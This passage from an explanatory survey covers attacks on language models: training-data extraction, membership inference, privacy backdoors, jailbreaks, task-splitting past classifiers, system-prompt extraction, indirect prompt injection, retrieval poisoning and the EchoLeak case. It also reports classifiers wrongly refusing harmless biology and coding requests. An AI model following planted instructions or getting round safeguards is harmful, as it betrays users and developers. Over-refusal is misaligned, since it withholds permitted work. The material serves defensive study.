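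The same comparison can reveal memorised text that nobody could extract in practice. For some books, a 50-token passage stood out from unseen text even though Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave it a probability of only 10⁻²⁷. This is good evidence of memorisation, but an attacker would need around 10²⁷ attempts to get the model to produce the passage once.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could extract training text from OpenAI's GPT-2. They prompted it with short snippets from the web, then searched the internet by hand for matches to its output. They confirmed about 600 memorised examples from a 40-gigabyte training set. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) later showed that this number was low because checking by hand was slow. The team used the same kind of attack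 on nine open models, but checked the output against a searchable index of training data. They found hundreds of thousands to millions of distinct 50-token sequences from the training data in a billion tokens of output from each model.

ChatGPT at first appeared to have memorised almost nothing. Researchers then found a way round its training as an assistant that made it produce memorised text 150 times as often. They spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 training examples, which they confirmed by matching the output against nine terabytes of public web text. They estimated that more queries would yield at least ten times as much. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. The method worked only on that model, but it showed that fine-tuning a model to behave as an assistant can hide memorised text without removing it.

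### Recovering whole books

Average rates hide large differences between documents. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. At every tenth character of each book, they gave the model a 50-token passage and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 tokens exactly. Because they had the weights, they could compute this probability directly instead of sampling thousands of answers.

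Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. Passages it would reproduce at least half the time covered 43% of *Harry Potter*, and passages it would reproduce at least once in a hundred tries covered 91%. Passages meeting the once-in-a-hundred threshold covered only 0.38% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the writers suing Meta. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the model generated a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book.

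The controls make these findings convincing. In books published after the Llama models were trained, the method found only copyright notices and popular quotations. A model not trained on whole copyrighted books also reproduced only famous quotations, which probably appeared elsewhere in its training data.

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because outsiders can't read the weights and the services add safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening passage, repeatedly asked for more, and counted only nearly exact matches of at least 100 words. The table gives their results for the first *Harry Potter* novel. The costs in the table exclude the initial attempts to get a model to start.

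| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest nearly exact passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request, while the other two required a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers used different settings for each model and mostly reported their most successful run, so the table can't be used to rank the models by risk. Most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The researchers recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the researchers' 90-day disclosure period ended in December 2025.

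These books are extreme cases because people have copied and quoted them all over the web. The results show that safeguards do not reliably stop a model from reproducing memorised text, but they are weak evidence of the risk to a private letter that appeared once in the training data. An attacker who wants the letter also has to know how it begins, or search through a lot of output without knowing which text is real.

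More recently, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that commercial models fine-tuned on some books could reproduce as much as 85–90% of other books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, and the researchers pooled 100 attempts at each one. With so much generated text and such detailed prompts, many five-word matches would occur by chance. Cooper accepts that some of the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real, and that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text it memorized earlier. The objection to the 85–90% figure is sound, because the study did not test unseen books to measure how much of it is due to chance.

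### Membership inference and its weakness on large models

Models usually have a lower loss on text they were trained on, but a low loss alone is weak evidence that a text was in the training data, since some text is easy for any model to predict. In the strongest attacks, the attacker therefore trains reference models, some with the text in question and some without it, and compares the target model with them.

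Suppose the target's average loss on a letter is 2.0 per token. The reference models that learned from the letter have an average loss of 2.1, and those that did not have an average of 2.6. In both groups, the losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The observed 2.0 is half a standard deviation below the first average and three below the second. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

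e^(−0.5²/2) ÷ e^(−3²/2) ≈ 79

so this loss is about 79 times as likely if the letter was in the training data. For a standard legal disclaimer, the two averages might be 1.0 and 1.1. A loss of 1.0 then gives a ratio of only 1.13, although it is lower than the loss on the letter.

Even with a ratio of 79, the letter may be unlikely to have been used. If the developer used only one in a thousand of the letters the attacker is checking, the ratio raises the probability that this one was used from 0.1% to about 7%. Researchers therefore often report how many training examples an attack finds while wrongly flagging only 1% of other texts. They also use the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen training example scores higher than a randomly chosen outside text. An attack that guesses has an AUC of 0.5.

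In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier attacks on language models had failed because they used too little computation. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights and used 128 reference models in each main attack. When the models saw each example once, as is common in pretraining, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, which is better than guessing but too weak to establish much about one document. Repetition helped the attacker, as training a model of 44 million weights twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

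Some earlier studies had reported an AUC of around 0.8, but Hayes and colleagues explain that many had compared older training text with newer text from outside the training set, so their attacks could succeed by detecting the date. The new experiments avoid this by splitting one dataset at random. They cover models of up to a billion weights, but the same method would be prohibitively expensive for an attacker to use on a leading commercial model. The researchers found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extraction, so a model that resists membership inference may still leak text.

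### Why fine-tuning data are more exposed

Companies usually fine-tune a model on a small dataset and go through it several times, so each example leaves a stronger trace. An attacker can often obtain the original model and use it as a reference. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares the two models at the tokens where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. If the text was in the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model usually still gives the correct token a higher probability than the original model does. On a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, this method found 66.3% of the training examples while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The best earlier method found 17.5%.

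The fine-tuning method strongly affects how many training examples the attack finds. LoRA, which needs less computation than full fine-tuning, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. On a collection of news articles, the attack found 99.0% of the examples after full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B and 17.6% after LoRA. For GPT-2, LoRA reduced the figure from 82.6% to 1.5%, hardly better than chance. LoRA is not a dependable defence, though, since the attack still found 46.7% of the examples when Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned with it on a different news collection. The attack also needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which a service can withhold.

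### Models built to leak their owner's data

Attackers can increase the leakage by tampering with a model before a company downloads it and fine-tunes it on private data. Researchers call the alteration a privacy backdoor.

*Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) shows how an attacker can make membership inference easier by tampering with a language model before it is fine-tuned. The attacker first makes the model memorise a list of texts. Fine-tuning then strengthens its memory of the texts that are also in the private dataset, while its memory of the rest fades, which widens the gap that membership inference relies on. In an experiment with medical records, the share of training examples that the attack found at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 2.4% to 93.3%. With a public set of personal details, it rose from 4.9% to 87.4%, and the tampered model performed as well as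 a normal one after fine-tuning. The experiments used a model with only 125 million weights, and the attacker had to have the candidate texts in advance.

In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered some of a model's weights so that a single fine-tuning example would overwrite them and later training would not change them. Someone who obtained the fine-tuned weights could then recover the example from them. They recovered dozens of examples from text and image classifiers, but not from chatbots.

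In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) extended the threat to conversational models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Their backdoor taught a model to repeat questions from its training on request, and the model also repeated questions it learned later from someone else's data. By querying the fine-tuned model, they recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private questions word for word, and up to 94.9% when they knew how the questions began. None of the defences tested (longer fine-tuning, a test for unusual recall and differentially private fine-tuning) stopped the attack without making the model much less useful.

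The attack works only if the company trains its model to predict users' questions as well as the answers. Several popular fine-tuning programs do this by default, so developers should check that setting. They should also prefer models from publishers they have reason to trust.

### Removing duplicates and blocking output

Repetition increases memorisation, so developers can start by deleting repeated text from the training data. *Merlin* summarises a 2022 experiment in which this deduplication cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold. But two of the open models that Nasr and colleagues tested had versions trained with and without deduplication, and the deduplicated versions leaked slightly more. For the model with 6.9 billion weights, memorised text made up 0.596% of the deduplicated version's output and 0.548% of the other version's. Near-duplicates that remain after deduplication may partly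 explain this. Deduplication is still worthwhile because it takes few resources and removes the worst cases, but it cannot protect a particular record.

Output filters compare a model's answer with a list of protected text and block matches. They suit famous books better than private records, because the operator must know what to look for. Small changes to the wording can defeat a filter that requires an exact match. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model without the filter.

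Training a model to paraphrase has similar limits. *ParaPO* (2025) describes a method that reduces verbatim copying but leaves the memorised text in the weights. It also reports that unlearning, which tries to remove particular material from a finished model, reduced one measure of book copying from 15.6 to 0 but reduced copying in creative writing only from 17.3 to 16.9.

Developers may do better to prevent memorisation in the first place. *Apertus* (2025) reports that a measure applied during training kept a 70-billion-weight model's word-for-word recall of test books at the level for unseen text, even for the books that appeared most often in training. The model seemed to reproduce books from earlier in training somewhat better than later ones, so the protection may not have been complete.

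### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can change the trained model. At each training step, the software computes a separate gradient for each example and clips, or shrinks, any gradient that exceeds a fixed size. It then adds random noise to the combined gradient before updating the weights. In the one-weight model, the true target gave a gradient of −9 and the false one gave 18. With a clipping limit of 1, these become −1 and 1, and enough noise makes it hard to tell which target was in the batch.

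Formally, take two datasets that differ in one example. For any set of possible trained models *S*,

Pr(the first dataset gives a model in *S*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(the second does) + δ

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Google's VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights, has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of outside examples can find at most about 7.4% of the training examples, however clever it is.

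*VaultGemma* (2025) reports a test on roughly a million training samples, with 50-token prompts and 50-token continuations. The test detected no memorisation in VaultGemma but found some in every ordinary Gemma model compared. Reducing memorisation also made the model considerably less capable. VaultGemma scored 11.24 on a trivia test, against 39.75 for an ordinary Gemma of the same size, and it performed about as well overall as models from five years earlier.

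The guarantee also covers only a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times. For seven identical sequences, the standard calculation raises ε from 2 to 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, which is practically no guarantee. Differential privacy therefore works best on deduplicated data.

Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning takes less compute, but it doesn't protect anything the model memorised in pretraining. Some developers also choose a large ε, assuming that real attacks fall far short of the theoretical limit. Feng and Tramèr showed that this is unsafe with an untrusted model, because their backdoor leaked almost as much as the limit allows. At an ε of 9, the limit e^ε is about 8,100, and an attacker who has tampered with the weights can get close to it.

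## Prompts written by the user

The prompt is the easiest of the four components to reach, and it changes the output without changing the weights. An attacker usually needs only an account, and can see the result within seconds, change a few words and try again. Poisoning training data is slower, and the attacker may wait months to learn whether it worked.

Most attacks by users are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Users also write prompts to read an application's hidden instructions or to run up its computing costs. Instructions that an outsider hides in a document are a different problem, because the user is usually the victim.

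### Why jailbreaks work

The best-known explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*. They proposed two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These objectives usually agree, but a user can write a request that makes them compete, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing a very unlikely continuation of the text. Training has penalised both, and these penalties sometimes outweigh the training to refuse. Once the model has begun an answer, pretraining also makes it more likely to continue than to reverse abruptly.

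Mismatched generalisation means that safety training covers a narrower range of text than pretraining. Pretraining text is enormously varied, whereas Villa and colleagues point out that safety examples are often limited to ordinary prose in a few common languages. A model can therefore understand a request in a form that its safety training never covered, and answer it as it would any other request.

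Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by using them to design attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, leading models of early 2023. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. In a control experiment, they kept the form of one attack but reversed its instructions, and it failed on every request. The attack evidently depended on the content of its instructions, not just its unusual layout.

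This is good evidence that both causes are real, though there may be others. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the reasons for some failures are still not well enough understood. It refines the explanation of the two causes by looking at which domains of language each stage of training covers.

The paper's 2023 success rates are out of date, but its argument about scale still applies. Wei and colleagues held that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves, because scale does not remove a conflict between training goals, and because a more capable model understands more kinds of request that safety training may have missed. They concluded that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, but developers now often use a small model to guard a large one.

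### What counts as a successful jailbreak

Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model gave an on-topic answer to the harmful request, even if the answer was inaccurate or useless. Anthropic now runs a much stricter test in which software checks whether the attacker achieved a concrete goal, such as encrypting files on a test machine. A model that looks weak on the first measure could look strong on the second.

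Whether a jailbreak counts as successful can depend on who judges it, as a dispute in June 2026 shows. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks, and had given a small group of trusted organisations the same weights with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the safeguards as broken. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker had claimed a jailbreak and that Anthropic denied it was a real one.

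Amazon researchers also found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could write the same demonstration code. So the safeguard had let through something it was set to block, but an attacker could have got the same help from other models.

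Anthropic has since proposed rating the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how much they let an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to use, and how easily other people could find them. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. The scale is sensible for deciding what to fix first but is a poor measure of robustness, because a jailbreak's score can fall when rival models improve, even if the safeguard is no stronger.

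The number of attempts matters as much as the judge, so a success rate means little unless the tester also states how many attempts the attacker had. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers, which screen prompts and answers, cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, an attacker would have a 51% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. Real attempts are not independent, however, just as the repeated tries with backdoor triggers were not, and a skilled attacker also learns from failures.

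The attacker's effort is harder to standardise. Attackers have beaten most published defences by adapting to them, so a test that replays a fixed list of old jailbreaks will make a new model look safer than it is. Figures for a hosted service also don't apply to downloadable models, because an attacker can use a downloaded model's gradients to search for prompts or alter its weights to remove the refusals.

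### Test results from late 2026

The most detailed recent results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September. Three outside organisations tried to get the model to help with cyberattacks while its safeguards were running.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but four with help from a weaker model |
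| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan, vulnerable code | Automated attacks on 24 scenarios | No working exploit |
| Gray Swan, questions | Automated attacks using 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information on two dual-use questions |

These results are strong compared with those of 2023, although they cover a narrower range of harm. They also don't rule out rare failures. If the 100 harmful questions were a random sample, finding no successful attacks would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no successes is roughly 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰).

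The number of successful attacks also depends on who judges them. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that one was help its policy allows, and that in the other ten the testers had divided a task into requests that were each allowed. The testers never gave Fable 5.1 the overall objective in those ten cases. Four of them ended in a working exploit, after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well unaided. That may be right, but the system card presents it as an expectation, not a test result. Any safeguard that judges requests one at a time can miss the overall objective when a task is divided this way.

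In Anthropic's automated test, the attacker is a language model without safeguards. It can call the target model up to 400 times, learns when a request has been blocked, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Anthropic has found no jailbreak of either model that it rates as critical, but it does not expect its classifiers to be perfect and thinks full robustness is probably impossible for any model.

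The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined the safeguards on Fable 5 in June. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's account doesn't include a success rate from those tests, so the verdict is hard to compare with other results.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques, which suggests that refusal training still has room to improve. These results can't be used to judge whether Astra is safer than Fable 5.1, because the two companies used different requests, attackers and criteria.

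Newer models do not always refuse more reliably. In Anthropic's tests, the model behind Fable 5.1, without its additional safeguards, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved the results. The higher rate of undesirable answers fits Wei and colleagues' view that capability alone doesn't make a model safe. Much of the protection in the table may therefore come from the classifiers.

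### What the safeguards cost ordinary users

Refusal training changes the weights so that the model declines harmful requests. It needs no extra software when the model runs, but training a model to refuse more can make it refuse harmless requests too. Anthropic found this with Claude Sonnet 5, which refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but wrongly refused more legitimate ones. The trade-off is not inevitable, since Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests while wrongly refusing fewer benign ones than most recent models.

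Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models. Developers write rules about what to allow, generate example conversations from those rules, and train the classifier to distinguish allowed conversations from disallowed ones. An input classifier checks the prompt, and an output classifier checks the answer. Checking the answer helps when the attacker has disguised the request, because the answer still has to contain something usable to be of value to the attacker. If a classifier on Fable 5 triggers, a less capable model answers instead.

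Wei and colleagues worried that a small classifier might be unable to interpret everything that the larger model can. Anthropic compensates with a safety margin. The classifier also blocks requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. The method seems to work, but it inconveniences legitimate users. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

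The disruption varies by user, so a model can be almost useless to a biologist even if few sessions are affected on average. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the average at less than 5% of sessions when the model launched. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the weaker model take over on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, met refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to the same report.

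Better classifiers can reduce the number of harmless requests that are blocked. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions. In August, after Anthropic had rewritten the rules and retrained the classifier, the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Organisations that do such work can apply for the less restricted version, and this arrangement continues for the November models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The protection therefore depends partly on how well Anthropic vets applicants.

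Most users a classifier flags are probably innocent, because attackers are rare. If one session in 10,000 is malicious and the classifier flags 5% of all sessions, including every malicious one, only one flagged session in 500 is malicious.

This also makes it hard to combine classifiers with limits on use. A rate limit alone only delays a patient attacker. At a 4.4% chance per attempt, success takes about 23 attempts on average, which a limit of ten a day would delay until the third day. Suspending an account after five blocked attempts would be more effective, since the attacker would have only about a 20% chance of success before losing the account. But if 5% of harmless sessions trigger the classifier, an ordinary user would be blocked five times in about 100 sessions. As a compromise, OpenAI applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers higher risk. All these measures are less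 effective if an attacker can easily open new accounts.

### Reading the hidden instructions

A system prompt is hidden only because the application does not display it. The model receives it as tokens in the same sequence as the user's message, and can repeat or summarise it like a document the user pastes in. Developers can add an instruction not to reveal the text, but that instruction competes with the user's requests, and a jailbreak can defeat it. Developers can also block exact copies of the prompt, but the model can still paraphrase it.

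Wang and colleagues describe two studies of prompt extraction. In one, researchers used an attack called HouYi to recover the internal prompts of commercial applications, including the writing assistant Writesonic, with access only to the applications themselves. In the other, researchers collected several candidate versions of a hidden prompt and estimated which most likely matched the real one. An attacker needs a check like this because a model can invent plausible instructions. A competitor who recovers the real prompt can copy much of an application's behaviour.

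Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts and does not try to prevent their extraction. Developers are usually advised not to put passwords, access keys or private data in a system prompt, and not to rely on it to enforce permissions. If a shopping assistant's system prompt is the only safeguard against showing one customer another's orders, a jailbreak may expose those orders. A database that returns only the logged-in customer's orders prevents this, whatever the model writes.

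### Prompts that exhaust computing resources

Attackers can use some prompts to make a service unavailable. A model produces its answer one token at a time, so a prompt that leads to a very long answer uses far more computing power than a simple question. Researchers call inputs designed to waste time or energy sponge examples. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who overloads a model that screens comments on a social network, and Xu and Parhi (2025), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, class denial of service as an attack on availability. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, 10,000 answers of 50,000 tokens each cost $20,000. An attacker who pays for each query bears that cost, so the financial risk is greatest for a company that offers a free chatbot and pays another firm to run the model. Caps on answer length, use per person and total spending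 limit most of the damage, but they also cut off some legitimate long tasks, and an attacker who uses up the budget under a spending cap can take the chatbot offline.

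## Instructions and false facts hidden in documents the model reads

When a user asks an assistant to summarise an email, the user writes one line of the prompt and the sender of the email writes much of the rest. A hostile sender can therefore use the model against the user without an account.

An attacker can plant an instruction for the model to follow or a false claim for it to repeat. Researchers call the first attack indirect prompt injection. They call the second retrieval poisoning when the false claim is planted in a collection that the system searches. Unlike poisoned training documents, neither kind of text changes the weights.

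### How outside text gets into the prompt

A prompt contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the surrounding software has fetched, such as search results, an open web page or an attached file. An agent's prompt grows as the agent works, because the software appends the result of every tool call before running the model again.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, describe several ways an attacker can get text into this sequence. The attacker can publish a page and wait for a search to find it, email the text to the victim, or trick the victim into pasting it. Text that a person viewing the page can't see may still reach the model, because many systems give the model the page's underlying text rather than its appearance on screen.

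The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. Developers put special markers between the parts, and training teaches the model to treat text after some markers as more authoritative. But this is only a learned tendency, and nothing in the calculation stops a sentence on a retrieved page from affecting the next token as a user's sentence would. A database program, by contrast, can receive commands and data through separate channels, so a customer's name never runs as a command.

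The model needs a document's contents to summarize it, so it can't ignore them. Users also sometimes want the model to follow instructions in a document, for example when they ask an agent to install a program using its manual. The model has to infer from context which instructions the user wants it to follow.

### From a planted instruction to the harm

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to compare three hotels and book the cheapest. One hotel's page contains an instruction to book that hotel whatever the price. The software fetches the three pages and adds them to the prompt. If the model follows the planted instruction, it produces a booking command for the wrong hotel, and the software carries it out because the traveller has authorised the agent to make bookings. Whoever planted the instruction can therefore spend the traveller's money without permission, by using the agent's. The same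 instruction would do much less harm in a chatbot without tools, which could only recommend the wrong hotel.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in early 2023, when companies had just begun to connect chatbots to search engines and email. They built mock applications on OpenAI's GPT-4 and an older model, with simulated tools for searching, handling email, reading an address book and saving notes. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, a search chatbot that ran on GPT-4. They planted the instructions for Bing Chat in pages on their own machines so that no other user would come across them.

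In one mock application, an email made the model forward the planted text to people in the address book, as a computer worm would. In another, the model saved a planted instruction in its notes, and the instruction took effect again in a later session. Bing Chat persuaded a researcher playing the user to give a name, then offered a link that would have passed the name to the attacker. The planted text stated only the goal, and the model generated the persuasive messages itself. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but similar text was not blocked when it came from a page.

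An attack on GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, was less reliable and became much weaker in larger programs. The researchers demonstrated that the attack was possible but did not report how often it succeeded.

### False facts in a searched collection

A planted falsehood needs no instruction, as with the invented hot-dog-eating championship.

Many systems use a retriever to choose which texts the language model reads. The retriever is a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar embeddings. The system computes an embedding for the question, scores every stored text by its similarity to the question, and puts the few highest-scoring texts into the prompt.

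Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and the system scores a pair of embeddings by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. A question at (0.6, 0.8) then scores 0.96 against a relevant article at (0.8, 0.6), and about 0.35 against an unrelated one at (0.96, −0.28). A planted text at (0.6, 0.8) scores 1 and ranks first. The score depends on a text's subject, not on whether the text is true.

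In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) identified two conditions a planted text must meet. The retriever must rank it highly for the question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. These conditions can conflict, because a copy of the question would rank very highly but contain no answer.

In their experiments, the attacker chose questions and false answers in advance and could add a few texts to the collection, but could not read the collection or query the model. In the harder version, the attacker also had no access to the retriever. With five planted texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the chosen questions. Five texts are about 0.0002% of that collection, but their small share hardly matters because only the top-ranked texts reach the prompt. If a system retrieves five texts and all five are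 planted, the prompt contains no genuine evidence. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later reported effective attacks with only one planted text per question.

The 97% figure applies only to questions the attacker had anticipated. Zou and colleagues also assumed the planted texts were already in the collection. A real attacker would have to edit Wikipedia without an editor reversing the change, get a website into the index, or have an insider's access to a company's files. Most of the comments Graf and colleagues planted were lost at the comparable stage of building a training set.

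Zou and colleagues found that rewording text and flagging unnatural text were both insufficient defences. Xu and Parhi describe a later defence, TrustRAG, which groups similar texts to find and remove planted ones, then checks the remaining texts against what the model already knows. The grouping seems better suited to catching several similar planted texts than a single one. The check can't settle questions about last week's news or a company's private files, and people often use retrieval because the model lacks that knowledge. Restricting who can add documents avoids both problems, but a system that searches the open web can't do this.

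Zou and colleagues considered planted instructions easier to detect than planted falsehoods, because earlier studies had detected such instructions with few errors. A year later, an attack on a widely used Microsoft product showed that detectors can miss instructions too.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this information by emailing an employee, who did not have to click on anything. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak.

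*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of an attack on Copilot. An employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with internal material. The email instructs the model to put sensitive information from the prompt into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser then contacts that address automatically, which sends the information to the attacker.

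Several safeguards failed. Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions, but these could be mistaken for ordinary instructions to the email's human recipient. Copilot's filter for external links missed the address, and the browser's list of permitted sites included a Microsoft service that could forward the request.

The attack could expose anything in Copilot's prompt, including the chat history, the names of the user and organisation, and whatever Copilot had retrieved from the mailbox, stored files, internal websites or Teams chats. This was a breach of confidentiality, because the attack copied information without altering it, though Ravia calls it a complete compromise of "data integrity".

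Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also records no known exploitation, and reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Ravia claims that existing public safeguards cannot block such attacks. This attack did get past Microsoft's safeguards, but the claim calls for some caution because Aim Security developed a commercial product to block such attacks.

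A similar attack, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the attack succeeded every time the researchers tested it. The attack sent the stolen information from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might have seen no trace of it.

Microsoft confirmed another Copilot flaw in 2026. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) reproduces the record, which describes the flaw as "AI command injection", the same wording as the EchoLeak entry, and rates its severity at 7.1. This flaw also let an outsider obtain information, but only if the user took some action. Microsoft issued a fix and listed it as not exploited.

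### How often injections succeed in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The competition involved the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several AI companies. Its 41 scenarios covered coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen.

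An attack generally had to cause a harmful action and keep the agent's final answer from revealing it. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check urgent emails. The attacker has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would see a normal-looking answer and miss the deadline.

Participants successfully attacked every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count all attempts, including the many that participants abandoned without submitting them for judging. Of the 67,634 attempts they submitted, 12.8% succeeded. The ranking of models is only approximate, because participants chose which models to attack and most models, but not Gemini, ran with extended reasoning off.

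The human participants' results in the competition can't be an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this kind, because machines can be better attackers than people. OpenAI tested GPT-Red, a model it trains to find weaknesses in other models, against GPT-5.1 in its own copy of the competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, while a real attacker usually has to guess.

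More recent figures come from the companies' system cards. VentureBeat reports the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and its article *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives browser results for Opus 4.8, released in May. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* was published in September 2026. Gray Swan, a security company, ran the competition.

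| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
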